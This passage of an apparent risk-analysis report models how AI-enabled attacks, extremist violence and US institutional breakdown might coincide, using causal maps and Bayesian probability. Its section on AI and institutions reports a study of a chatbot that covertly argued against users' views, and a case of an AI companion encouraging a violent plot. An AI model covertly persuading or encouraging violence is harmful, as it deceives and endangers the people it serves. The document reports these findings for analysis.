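In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Turchin forecast that instability was likely to grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. He and Andrey Korotayev reported in 2020 that demonstrations and riots had increased. The forecast got the direction right, but it was easy to satisfy because Turchin gave no probability and no threshold for how much instability would count. He also relied partly on a 50-year cycle in American violence, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and three peaks are weak evidence for a cycle.

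The Task Force's results are also a problem for Turchin's theory. Goldstone and colleagues tested inequality, public debt and demographic pressure, and none improved the forecasts. Turchin could answer that slow pressures needn't show up two years before a crisis, and that the importance of factionalism supports his emphasis on conflict within the elite. An analyst can reasonably treat his pressures as raising the risk of event I, but the theory gives no probability for any particular five-year period.

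### Setting a range for event I

A failed transfer of power and open defiance of a court are different enough that the analyst should estimate them separately.

The period contains one presidential transfer, in January 2029. Suppose, for illustration, that none of the 60 presidential elections up to 2024 would have qualified. Adding half an event, as before, gives 0.5/60, or 0.8 per cent. That is probably too low, because it does not account for how hard Trump tried to stay in office after the 2020 election. An analyst might instead assume a 40 per cent chance that powerful people seriously try to block the transfer, and a 10 per cent chance that such an attempt succeeds, which gives 4 per cent.

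The midterms should lower this figure slightly. Suppose an orderly midterm has a 95 per cent chance of happening if the 2029 transfer is going to succeed, and a 70 per cent chance if it is going to fail. The chance of failure is then

(0.04 × 0.70) / (0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.95) = 3 per cent.

For defiance of the courts, Bright Line Watch gives several forecasts of a related event: an executive branch official directs federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027 or 2028. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 45 per cent, while AI forecasters and the experts, after correction for pessimism, ranged from 11 to 24 per cent. Event I is much narrower, since the government must openly defy a final ruling for more than 30 days. The analyst therefore has to guess what share of such directions would go that far. The table uses 11 and 45 per cent as the ends of its second row, and all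 its other numbers are illustrative:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed transfer in January 2029 | 0.8% | 3% | 8% |
| Direction not to enforce a court order, 2027–2028 | 11% | 20% | 45% |
| Share that becomes open defiance of a final ruling | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Chance of such defiance in five years | 1.4% | 5% | 26% |
| Chance of event I in five years | 2% | 8% | 32% |

The fourth row extends a two-year forecast to five years by assuming a constant risk, although a new president should take office in 2029. Bright Line Watch's experts expect it to matter a great deal who that is. On average, they predict a democracy rating of 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins in 2028, and 49 if a Trump-endorsed Republican does.

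The last row is also calculated as if the two routes to event I were independent. They probably aren't, because a government that defies the courts may be more willing to block its successor. But even if every failed transfer came with defiance of a court, the middle estimate would fall only from 8 to 5 per cent.

The Task Force's alarms offer a rough check, although they concern civil wars and larger changes of regime. A country that stayed outside the riskiest fifth for five years would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of an onset, at 0.3 per cent a year, compared with about 31 per cent, at 7.2 per cent a year, for one that stayed inside it. Much of the disagreement between Walter and her critics is about which group the United States now belongs to.

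## Tracing how each threat affects the others

Separate estimates for an AI-enabled attack (A), organised armed violence (E) and institutional breakdown (I) do not show whether these events would make one another more likely. To find out, an analyst draws a map of causes and tests each arrow on it. The map has six possible arrows, because each event could affect the other two.

### The stress-trigger-crisis model

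The Cascade Institute's stress-trigger-crisis model is a useful starting point for the map. *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024) compares a system to a ball rolling near the bottom of a valley. Slow stresses make the valley shallower, and a fast trigger gives the ball a push. A push that would hardly matter in a deep valley can send the ball out of a shallow one. The ball may then roll back, settle in a different valley, or keep moving without settling.

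Lawrence and colleagues call the unsettled state a systemic crisis when it does major harm. By this definition, a country that has become a stable dictatorship is no longer in crisis. An analyst interested in event I therefore needs to record which state the country settles into, as well as whether it left its earlier stable state.

Analysts have been advised to concentrate on stresses, the underlying conditions that make a crisis more likely, because they are easier to foresee than the triggers that set it off. During Canada's record wildfires of 2023, several leaders focused on triggers, blaming lightning and campfires, and refused to consider why the fires had become so destructive. The advice fits extremism less well than wildfires, because police can stop a trigger such as a planned attack, which isn't possible with lightning.

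The model has four pathways by which trouble in one system can reach another. Each has a possible American example:

- Stresses can worsen one another. Distrust of elections makes it harder to recruit election workers, and understaffed offices make mistakes that deepen the distrust.
- A stress in one system can produce a trigger in another. Anxiety about jobs lost to AI, an economic stress, could lead someone to shoot a politician.
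- A crisis in one system can add to the stresses in another, or trigger a crisis there. A week-long blackout could use up a state's emergency funds just before an election.
- Two crises can change each other's course. A president's refusal to leave office might bring armed groups onto the streets, and their violence might give him a pretext for emergency powers.

### Drawing the map

Lawrence and colleagues use two kinds of diagram. A domino diagram runs from left to right in order of time, like this:

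growing distrust + cyberattack on county computers → delayed count → refusal to certify → armed groups outside the counting centre

Distrust may have grown for decades, but the analyst places it on the timeline at the point where it became severe. An effect can't come before its cause, so the arrows in a domino diagram only point forward and can't form a loop. A feedback diagram has no timeline and arranges the causes in a circle. In this example, frightened election workers resign, which slows the next count and brings the armed groups back.

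Marking each arrow with a plus or a minus helps to tell vicious circles from stabilising ones. A plus means that more of the cause produces more of the effect, and a minus means that it produces less. A loop reinforces itself if it has no minus signs or an even number of them, and dampens itself if it has an odd number. For example, more threats against officials lead to more police protection (plus), and more protection leads to fewer threats (minus), so this loop dampens itself. The Cascade guide allows for dampening loops in more advanced work, but its diagrams show only reinforcing ones. An analyst who copies them will find a spiral because she has left out any loops that could dampen it.

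The guide recommends at most 12 elements, each clearly distinct. An element with many arrows pointing to it needs particular care. Suppose officials refuse to certify an election result after a cyberattack and a false rumour of fraud. If either would have been enough pretext, the refusal is "over-determined", and preventing only the cyberattack would not have prevented it. If the officials needed both, preventing either one would have been enough.

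For the three hazards, the map has these six links:

| Link | Mechanism | Best evidence | Strength of evidence | Dampening effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI misuse → institutions | Attacks or fakes disrupt a vote or make people reject the result | Persuasion experiments and the 2026 midterms | Strong that AI can persuade, weak that this threatens a transfer of power | Paper ballots, and chatbots that correct false claims |
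| AI misuse → extremism | Chatbots encourage violent plans, or fear of AI becomes a motive | Individual cases since 2021 | Moderate that it happens, weak that it happens often | AI conversations that reduce conspiracy beliefs, and regulation that addresses grievances |
| Extremism → institutions | Threats make officials resign or change their decisions | Attacks on government targets and testimony from Congress | Moderate | Police protection, public backlash and legal reform |
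| Institutions → extremism | Pardons, disputed results and weak enforcement encourage violence | Militias after the 2025 clemency, and rumours after the midterms | Weak, and the direction may differ between groups | Leaders who accept defeat |
| Institutions → AI misuse | Fewer people are available to prevent attacks | Staff losses in federal agencies | Strong that capacity fell, weak that more attacks succeeded | Defence by states and companies |
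| Extremism → AI misuse | Groups look for new means of attack | Boko Haram's AI units | Strong for demand, weak for event A | Model safeguards, and older weapons that are easier to use |

### AI misuse and institutions

The best measurements of AI's political influence come from persuasion experiments. 404 Media describes one, published in *Nature*, in which a chatbot argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations with 2,306 Americans in August and September 2024. The pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video ads in the two previous elections. According to the think tank AEI, the effects were larger in Canada and Poland. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed AI-written message. For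 one model, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

Chatbots can also persuade people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The chatbots mainly changed attitudes among people who didn't yet support the cause and actions among people who already did.

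In experiments like these, the researchers arrange the political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion when the subject has to come up naturally. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group had a version that argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0 to 0.069), where a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert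 chatbot would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The covert chatbot had so little effect partly because it rarely had a chance to argue about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had had a conversation that mentioned the subject. The researchers then showed all users economic news and suggested topics, but the figure rose to only 60 per cent. A chatbot would probably have fewer chances to argue about many other issues, since users mentioned abortion, immigration and the war with Iran less often than jobs and the economy.

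Reaching voters seems to be a bigger obstacle to chatbot persuasion than cost. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate of $48 to $75 to persuade a voter by chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods, but traditional methods still work better on a large scale.

AI had no obvious effect on the outcome of the 2026 midterms. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, and that 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Republicans lost both chambers of Congress. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. These results are weak evidence about the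 ads' effect, because nobody knows how the losers would have done without them.

Few voters relied on chatbots for information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8 per cent of US adults said they had asked a chatbot about the election. Chatbots' answers about how, when and where to vote were mostly accurate 92 to 95 per cent of the time. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Brennan Center tests in which popular chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, even ones they had made. It also reports that OpenAI stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 false stories in real news outlets.

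None of this is direct evidence about event I. If an AI-generated ad changes somebody's vote, the election still has a lawful winner. To endanger the transfer of power, AI would have to disrupt the count or convince enough officials and voters that the result was false. Bode and Groome report that election officials worry AI-generated content will undermine trust in the process, but none of these experiments measured whether people would accept a defeat.

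Disinformation doesn't count as event A either, because that event requires the loss of an essential service. An analyst therefore can't use the experiments to estimate how likely event I would be after event A. She would need evidence about cyberattacks or blackouts that interrupted an election. Paper ballots would limit the damage from an attack on computers, since officials could count them by hand.

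### AI misuse and extremism

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with an AI companion that encouraged him. But he had already applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family, so he probably had the idea before he created the companion. The case is good evidence that a chatbot can encourage a violent plan, but not that it can make a peaceful person violent.

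Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that encouragement may be the greater danger, since their chatbots were best at getting people to act on views they already held. But an action like signing a petition is very far from killing someone, and nobody could ethically run the same experiment on violence. There is also evidence of the opposite effect. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. However, the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot that would challenge them, while an extremist can look for one that agrees with him.

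AI can also be a grievance. In a report summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026), Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argues that terrorism researchers have concentrated on the misuse of AI and neglected this possibility. McCabe's *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026) compares the record of anti-AI violence with how earlier terrorist causes emerged.

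The known incidents are few and varied. In April 2026, 13 bullets hit the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and investigators reportedly found a note that read "No Data Centers". Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* discusses this shooting and another case from the same month, but cautions that two incidents don't establish a unified movement. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence* adds the case of a Texas man arrested near OpenAI's headquarters with kerosene, a lighter and an anti-AI manifesto.

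AlterNet's list also includes an attack on a San Diego mosque, because the two attackers complained of "AI slop" (poor-quality AI-generated content). *Failure to Protect* (2026), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, says the attackers were inspired by hate and referred to the man who attacked mosques in Christchurch in 2019. Counting this as anti-AI violence probably means blaming AI for an attack that would have happened without it.

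The Soufan Center (2025) points out that future violence may depend less on what AI does to jobs than on what people believe it is doing. If so, reassuring employment figures might not help much. Combs (2026) reports in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate, and that regulation and attention to their concerns could reduce the danger. The researchers he interviewed also warned against treating lawful opposition as extremism, which might leave opponents with fewer peaceful ways to be heard. Most of the known suspects apparently acted alone, so even a large increase in such incidents might barely raise the chance of event E.

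### Extremism and institutions

Violence can weaken an institution by frightening the people who run it. The Senate committee's Democratic staff report that 35 per cent of violent events in the United States in the first half of 2025 targeted government staff or buildings, more than twice the share in 2024. That June, a gunman assassinated Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House of Representatives, and her husband. The total number of attacks also rose in 2025, so the number of attacks on government almost certainly rose too, not only their share.

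Threats have sometimes influenced the decisions that event I depends on. After the attack on the Capitol, Peter Meijer, then a Republican congressman, said that some colleagues had believed they should certify the 2020 result but feared for their families' safety if they did. This is second-hand testimony, and those colleagues may have preferred to give fear, rather than ambition, as their reason. It is still more relevant than a count of attacks, because it describes how a threat could change an official act without being carried out.

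Terrorist groups rarely achieve their policy goals, but they can still damage institutions. In a 2006 study of 28 terrorist groups, the political scientist Max Abrahms found that they had achieved only 7 per cent of their 42 policy goals. But if a group's threats drove out the most experienced election officials in a few closely contested counties, the next count could be slower and easier to dispute.

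Protection reduces this danger but may move it elsewhere. According to HSToday's *Decreasing Counterterrorism Funding Amid Rising Terrorist Chatter*, the Trump administration asked for $58 million in emergency funds to protect the executive branch and the Supreme Court, and Congress sought another $30 million for its own security. Veilleux-Lepage suggests that when prominent targets such as technology executives become harder to attack, the threat may move to local officials without guards (cited in Soufan Center, 2026). So far, threats have not stopped officials from running elections, including the 2026 midterms.

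### Institutions and extremism

In January 2025, President Trump granted clemency to about 1,500 people over the attack on the Capitol, including leaders of the Oath Keepers and the Proud Boys. This could encourage violence by returning experienced leaders to their groups and making others expect the same treatment. According to an article in Just Security, the removal of FBI agents who had investigated the attack may also embolden extremists who already consider the system rigged.

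Later events only weakly support this. The Oath Keepers are still struggling to rebuild, and right-wing attacks fell in the first half of 2025, perhaps because, as Byman and McCabe suggested, the government had adopted policies that some extremists wanted. The same policies might anger left-wing extremists, so a single arrow from institutions to "extremism" could combine two opposite effects. It is also too early to dismiss the effect of the clemency, because a promise of clemency would matter most when a president had something to gain from violence.

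The midterms offer better evidence about disputed results. Open Measures' *After the Vote* reports that thousands of accounts posted about power cuts and machine errors on election day and speculated that these were deliberate. The fraud rumours faded quickly after Trump told the *New York Times* that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later shared posts questioning the election's honesty, but Open Measures saw no wider revival of the rumours and no action on the streets.

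This looks like a strong dampening effect, in which a leader's acceptance of defeat removes the reason to mobilise. However, the size of the Democratic victory, which became clear at about the same time, might have discouraged the rumours anyway. Trump's later posts failed to revive them, which fits that explanation. A close presidential election would be a harder test, because activists could hope to change the winner by putting pressure on a few counties.

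### Institutions and AI misuse

Governments can make attacks easier by losing the people who prevent them. Levitt (2026) argues in *The Looming Terrorist Threats to America* that US counterterrorism officials now have fewer resources, more duties and new threats to deal with. The Trump administration has moved some of them to immigration enforcement and removed others who investigated the attack on the Capitol. About 300 FBI agents have left since Trump's second term began. Levitt argues that the administration has also diverted money and staff from terrorism cases by classifying drug cartels as terrorist organisations.

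Other counts also show the decline. According to the Senate committee's Democratic staff, the Justice Department's National Security Division has lost nearly 38 per cent of its personnel. A network of former employees estimated that about half of the division's counterterrorism prosecutors had left by March (Fortune, 2026). The department replied that there were no known or credible threats to the country. All these figures measure staffing, and agencies can lose people without losing an equal share of their effectiveness.

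Some evidence suggests that cyber defence services have been lost. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps utilities, hospitals and election offices find weaknesses before attackers do, lost more than a third of its workforce in 2025. Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026) reports that CISA also reduced its searches for intruders and halted much of its work with election officials. OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025) reports that, according to California's election security agencies, CISA gave them little or no help with a special election in November 2025. CISA replied that its experts were ready to advise anyone who asked.

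It is much harder to show that attackers benefited from the cuts. Nextgov's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts* (2026) reports cyberattacks on utilities in at least 12 states during the war with Iran, and some officials suspect Iran was responsible. But the war gave Iran a reason to attack regardless of CISA's staffing. To isolate the effect of the cuts, an analyst could compare utilities that lost CISA's help with similar ones that kept it, and check whether those that lost it were breached more often or took longer to recover. The orderly midterms suggest that states managed with less federal help, at least in an election without a known major attack.

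These cuts are a stress that reduces response capacity. They are not event I either, because a government can lawfully decide to employ fewer people. A disputed inauguration in January 2029 that left CISA's staff unsure whose orders to follow would be a closer match. An attack might then do more damage than usual, but no comparable American case exists to help estimate how much.

### Extremism and AI misuse

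Violent groups have an obvious reason to want AI. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed terrorist attacks, and that better access to information could overcome both. Boko Haram's specialist units, which Juelich learned of from former members, show that at least one group has acted on its interest in AI. But AI may not help these groups much, because people who are bad at logistics may also be bad at judging whether a chatbot's plan would work.

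Demand for AI is also different from demand for event A. Most groups want to kill or frighten particular people, which doesn't require a week-long blackout. Those that do want a blackout may prefer weapons they already understand. For example, the neo-Nazi leader convicted in 2025 of plotting to cut off Baltimore's electricity had planned to use guns.

Developers and government institutes nevertheless treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. The paper ends with nine predictions that later events could prove wrong, which makes it more useful to an analyst than a general warning. Until there is better evidence, a larger extremist movement is a reason to expect more attempts to misuse AI, but only a slight reason to raise the estimated probability of event A.

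### Effects that reduce the danger

Attacks often provoke responses that make further attacks harder. In August 1998, a bomb planted by the Real IRA killed 29 people in Omagh, Northern Ireland. Public outrage was so great that the group declared a ceasefire within weeks, and the peace process survived. But if a government responds by punishing a whole community for the crimes of a few, it may bring the extremists new recruits.

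Regulation after an incident can protect against the next one. About three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021, the federal government ordered major pipeline companies to report cyber incidents and appoint someone to coordinate their defences. Congress took almost two years after the attack on the Capitol to reform the counting of electoral votes. An objection now needs the support of a fifth of each chamber, up from one member of each.

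The delay matters because a reinforcing effect may be faster. If an attack in October 2028 brought armed groups onto the streets in November, a law passed in 2030 would come too late for the 2029 inauguration. Analysts should therefore record how long each effect takes, as well as its direction.

AI-assisted defence could act much sooner, for example by helping companies fix their software before anyone attacks it. But dampening measures can have side effects. Subrahmanian expects AI to strengthen counterterrorism tools but also to increase the risks of surveillance, and people who feel watched by the government may trust it less. The map then needs one arrow for the attacks that surveillance prevents and another for the distrust it creates.

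### Common mistakes

A diagram with 12 elements has room for 132 arrows (12 × 11), and an inventive analyst can think of a story for nearly all of them. Lawrence and colleagues criticise the World Economic Forum's risk maps for showing only static correlations between risks that people perceive as connected. Their own diagrams can have a similar weakness because they allow intuition as a source. A sensible rule is to draw a solid arrow only if there is evidence that the effect would be smaller without the cause, and a dotted arrow if the link is plausible but untested.

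An analyst can also easily count one effect twice. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that election officials face threats of violence because of misinformation, some of it related to AI. This is a chain from AI to extremism to institutions. If the analyst also uses these threats as evidence for a direct arrow from AI to institutions, she counts them twice. She can make the same mistake by giving one cause two names. Suppose she raises the chance of event E by 20 per cent for "weak enforcement" and by another 20 per cent for "FBI staff losses". The total increase is 44 per cent (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), although both labels may refer to the same missing agents.

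Mistaking correlation for cause is harder to notice. Imagine 1,000 counties, 200 of them with very high distrust of elections. Armed protesters gather outside the election office in half of those 200, and the chief election official resigns in half. In the other 800 counties, each of these events happens in 10 per cent. Suppose also that the protests have no effect on resignations, so the two are independent within each group.

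| | High distrust | Low distrust | All counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| With armed protests | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| With both protests and a resignation | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| With a resignation but no protest | 50 | 72 | 122 |

Officials resigned in 58 of the 180 counties with protests, or 32 per cent, and in 122 of the 820 without them, or 15 per cent. Distrust explains the whole difference, as an analyst can see by comparing counties with similar levels of distrust. In the high-distrust counties, half of the officials resigned whether or not anyone protested.

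## Calculating the chance that threats coincide

The middle estimates were 10 per cent for an AI-enabled attack that cuts off an essential service (A), 14 per cent for deadly organised violence (E) and 8 per cent for institutional breakdown (I). Rounder numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow, so the illustrative case now uses 10 per cent for A, 10 per cent for E and 5 per cent for I. If the three events are independent, the chance that all of them happen within the five years is

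0.10 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent.

That is one chance in 2,000, and an analyst who stopped there might decide that the combination isn't worth planning for.

### What the separate probabilities allow

In 10,000 possible versions of the five years, A would happen in 1,000, E in 1,000 and I in 500. All three could happen together in at most 500 versions, if A and E happened every time I did. They could also never coincide, since the three events could fall in 2,500 separate versions. The separate probabilities therefore allow a joint probability anywhere from 0 to 5 per cent, and the top of that range is 100 times the figure for independent events.

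Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. For n events, the joint probability can't be higher than the smallest separate probability, or lower than either zero or the sum of the separate probabilities minus (n − 1). *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves that the same limits hold for events whose probabilities depend on stated conditions. In the illustrative case, 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 − 2 is negative, so the lower limit is zero. The lower limit is above zero only when the events are likely. For example, three events with a 90 per cent chance each have at least a 70 per cent chance of coinciding.

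Evidence about pairs of events can narrow the range. For example, if A and E happen together in no more than 2 per cent of five-year periods, then all three events can't happen together in more than 2 per cent.

### Adding a common driver

Suppose that S is a long and unpopular war, with a 20 per cent chance of happening in the period. It could give a foreign government a reason to attack American utilities, give extremists a grievance, and give a president a pretext for defying the courts. With S, A and E each have a 30 per cent chance and I has a 20 per cent chance. Without S, A and E each have a 5 per cent chance and I has a 1.25 per cent chance. These numbers leave the separate probabilities where they were:

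A: 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.06 + 0.04 = 10 per cent

E: the same calculation, 10 per cent

I: 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.0125 = 0.04 + 0.01 = 5 per cent

To find the joint probability, the analyst multiplies the three chances within each situation, weights the result by how likely that situation is, and adds the two:

With S: 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.0036

Without S: 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.0125 = 0.000025

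Total: 0.003625, or 0.3625 per cent

This is about seven times the figure for independent events, although no event causes another and each is as likely as before. More than 99 per cent of the joint probability comes from the futures with a war. The effect is much smaller for two events, since the chance that A and E both happen only doubles, from 1 to 2 per cent. An analyst who checked the historical record for pairs of events could therefore find only a modest connection and underestimate the chance of all three happening together.

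### Adding a causal link

The events may also affect one another. Suppose that a major attack and deadly political violence together raise the chance of institutional breakdown to 50 per cent with S and 5 per cent without it. If only one of them happens, or neither, the chance of I stays at 20 or 1.25 per cent. The joint probability becomes:

With S: 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.009

Without S: 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0001

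Total: 0.0091, or 0.91 per cent

That is about 18 times the original figure, or one chance in 110. I also becomes more likely overall. With S, both A and E happen 9 per cent of the time (0.30 × 0.30), and without S 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so:

I with S: 0.09 × 0.50 + 0.91 × 0.20 = 0.227

I without S: 0.0025 × 0.05 + 0.9975 × 0.0125 = 0.0126

I overall: 0.20 × 0.227 + 0.80 × 0.0126 = 0.0555, or about 5.5 per cent

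If the original 5 per cent was meant to cover every route to institutional breakdown, this counts one route twice. The analyst can correct it by lowering the 20 per cent figure to about 17 per cent, which brings I back to 5 per cent. The joint probability stays at 0.91 per cent because its calculation doesn't use that figure.

### The case as a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an event and each arrow means that one event changes the probability of another. This network has four nodes and five arrows: S → A, S → E, S → I, A → I and E → I. Every node also needs a table of its probabilities under each combination of its direct causes. S has no causes in the diagram, so it needs only its own 20 per cent. All the numbers are illustrative:

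| Event | With S | Without S |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 5% |
| E | 30% | 5% |
| I, unless both A and E happen | 20% | 1.25% |
| I, if both A and E happen | 50% | 5% |

The probability of any complete outcome is the product of one entry for each node:

P(S, A, E, I) = P(S) × P(A given S) × P(E given S) × P(I given S, A and E)

Leaving out an arrow between A and E assumes that an analyst who already knows whether there is a war (S) learns nothing more about E from hearing that A has happened. If she doesn't know about S, news of the attack raises her probability for S from 20 to 60 per cent (0.06 / 0.10), and so her probability for E from 10 to 20 per cent. A war would be easy to notice, but other common drivers, such as distrust, may be hard to observe directly.

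*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies such networks to AI-enabled cyberattacks. It uses networks rather than simple trees of events partly because trees handle shared causes and feedback less well. For example, if an attacker's skill affects several steps of an attack, the paper recommends making skill a common parent of those steps.

An analyst who knows that two risks move together, but not why, can use a copula, a mathematical function that describes how closely the risks are linked without changing their separate probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends copulas for correlated failures but notes that choosing the right one can be difficult. For the illustrative case, naming a common driver is more useful, because people can argue about whether a war would have these effects.

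The network has no dates, so the 50 per cent figure has to allow for attacks that come too late. An attack in 2030, for example, can't cause a failed inauguration in January 2029. The network's arrows also can't form a loop, so the analyst needs a model that represents change over time to include feedback, such as institutional breakdown leading to more violence.

### Dependence and expected loss

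Expected loss is the average harm over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that linked threats need not have a higher expected loss than independent ones if losses simply add, because the expected total is the sum of the separate expected losses in both cases. The losses must be in the same units and cover the same period, and no harm can be counted twice.

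Suppose, for illustration, that each event does 100 units of harm. The expected loss is 0.10 × 100 + 0.10 × 100 + 0.05 × 100 = 25 units, with or without the common driver. The distribution of outcomes is different, though:

| Total harm | Independent | With common driver | With causal link as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.95% | 79.14% | 79.14% |
| 100 | 21.15% | 17.09% | 17.09% |
| 200 | 1.85% | 3.41% | 2.87% |
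| 300 | 0.05% | 0.36% | 0.91% |
| Expected loss | 25 | 25 | 25.5 |

The common driver makes all three events about seven times as likely to occur together, but it also makes it slightly more likely that none occurs, because the events are concentrated in fewer possible futures. A country with a strong common driver could therefore go longer without any of these events than a country without one, and still face a greater danger of all three.

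The causal link raises the expected loss to 25.5 units because it makes I more likely. Expected loss can also rise if one event makes another more harmful. Suppose the three events together exhaust the country's response capacity and do 1,000 units of harm instead of 300. The extra 700 units add 700 × 0.0091, or 6.4 units, to the expected loss, which becomes about 32. If the events were independent, the same extra harm would add only 0.35 units, so in this case dependence affects the average loss as well as the extremes.

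Financial analysts face the same problem when they add up the risks in a portfolio. *Extended Convolution Bounds on the Fréchet Problem* (2025) notes that assumptions about how risks depend on each other strongly affect measures of very large losses, even when the separate risks are known. Paté-Cornell adds that expected loss is not enough for a risk-averse decision-maker, who gives extra weight to extreme losses. A government that can recover from 100 units of harm but not from 300 has good reason to care more about the worst outcomes, at the bottom of the harm column, than about the average.

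### Engineering risk analysis without statistics

No country has a record of A, E and I all happening together, so nobody can estimate their joint probability by counting past cases. Paté-Cornell's procedure is designed for such situations. The analyst lists the ways the whole system could fail, as completely as current knowledge allows, then groups them into classes because scenarios can differ in endless details. Each class includes component failures, human actions, and external events, such as earthquakes, that can affect every component at once.

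She then gives each event a probability, using whatever evidence exists: records of the system itself, data from similar systems, tests, models and expert judgement. Paté-Cornell recommends asking experts only about the parts they know well. To combine the events, the analyst uses the rule

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

which takes account of dependence as long as the second probability really does assume that A has happened. Finally, she estimates the harm in each class of scenario and updates the model as new evidence arrives.

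Paté-Cornell's best example is her study with Paul Fischbeck of the space shuttle's heat shield. About 25,000 black tiles protected the shuttle during re-entry, and no mission had yet failed because of them. Across the tiled surface, the researchers mapped the heat, the density of debris hits, the aerodynamic forces that could pull off neighbouring tiles, and the vulnerability of the parts underneath. They estimated that tile failure would destroy about one mission in 1,000, roughly a tenth of the total risk, and identified the most critical areas.

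One reviewer rejected the study because it wasn't based on "data", by which he meant missions lost because of the tiles. In 2003, a piece of insulation from the external tank struck the left wing of the shuttle *Columbia*. Hot gas entered the damaged wing on re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. One accident can't confirm an estimate of one in 1,000, but the study had identified debris as a danger ten years earlier and had proposed improving the tank's insulation.

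In *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses*, Paté-Cornell disagrees with critics who say that such methods suit machines but not people. Her study of anaesthesia accidents found that ordinary distraction and incompetence contributed more to the risk than drug or alcohol abuse by doctors, which was the hospitals' main worry. It also found that formal recertification could reduce the risk by 23 to 29 per cent. With Paul Kucik, she has modelled an insurgency in the Philippines in which each side chooses its moves in response to the other's. Analysing extremists who wait for an attack or a disputed election before acting would require a similar model.

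Still, analysts have less evidence about political institutions than about tiles, which engineers can test, or anaesthesia, which thousands of patients undergo every day. Analysts have some evidence about cyberattacks and extremist violence separately. But nobody has observed how American institutions behave after a week-long blackout and a year of deadly political violence, so the 50 per cent figure rests almost entirely on judgement.

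### Testing which numbers matter

Changing one input at a time, as the analyst did for event A, is a sensitivity test. The ranges in this table are illustrative, and the starting point is the joint probability of 0.91 per cent:

| Input | Starting value | Range | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of S | 20% | 10–30% | 0.46–1.36% |
| Chance of A, with S | 30% | 20–40% | 0.61–1.21% |
| Chance of I after both A and E, with S | 50% | 5–80% | 0.10–1.45% |
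| Chance of I after both A and E, without S | 5% | 1.25–20% | 0.90–0.94% |

The chance of I after both A and E during a war matters most, because it has the widest range and affects nearly all of the joint probability. At the low end of that range, the attacks unite the country and make institutional breakdown less likely than it would otherwise be in wartime. Even then, the joint probability is twice the figure for independent events, because the events share a common driver. Varying the chance of I without a war sixteenfold hardly changes the joint probability, so further research on that number would be a poor use of time.

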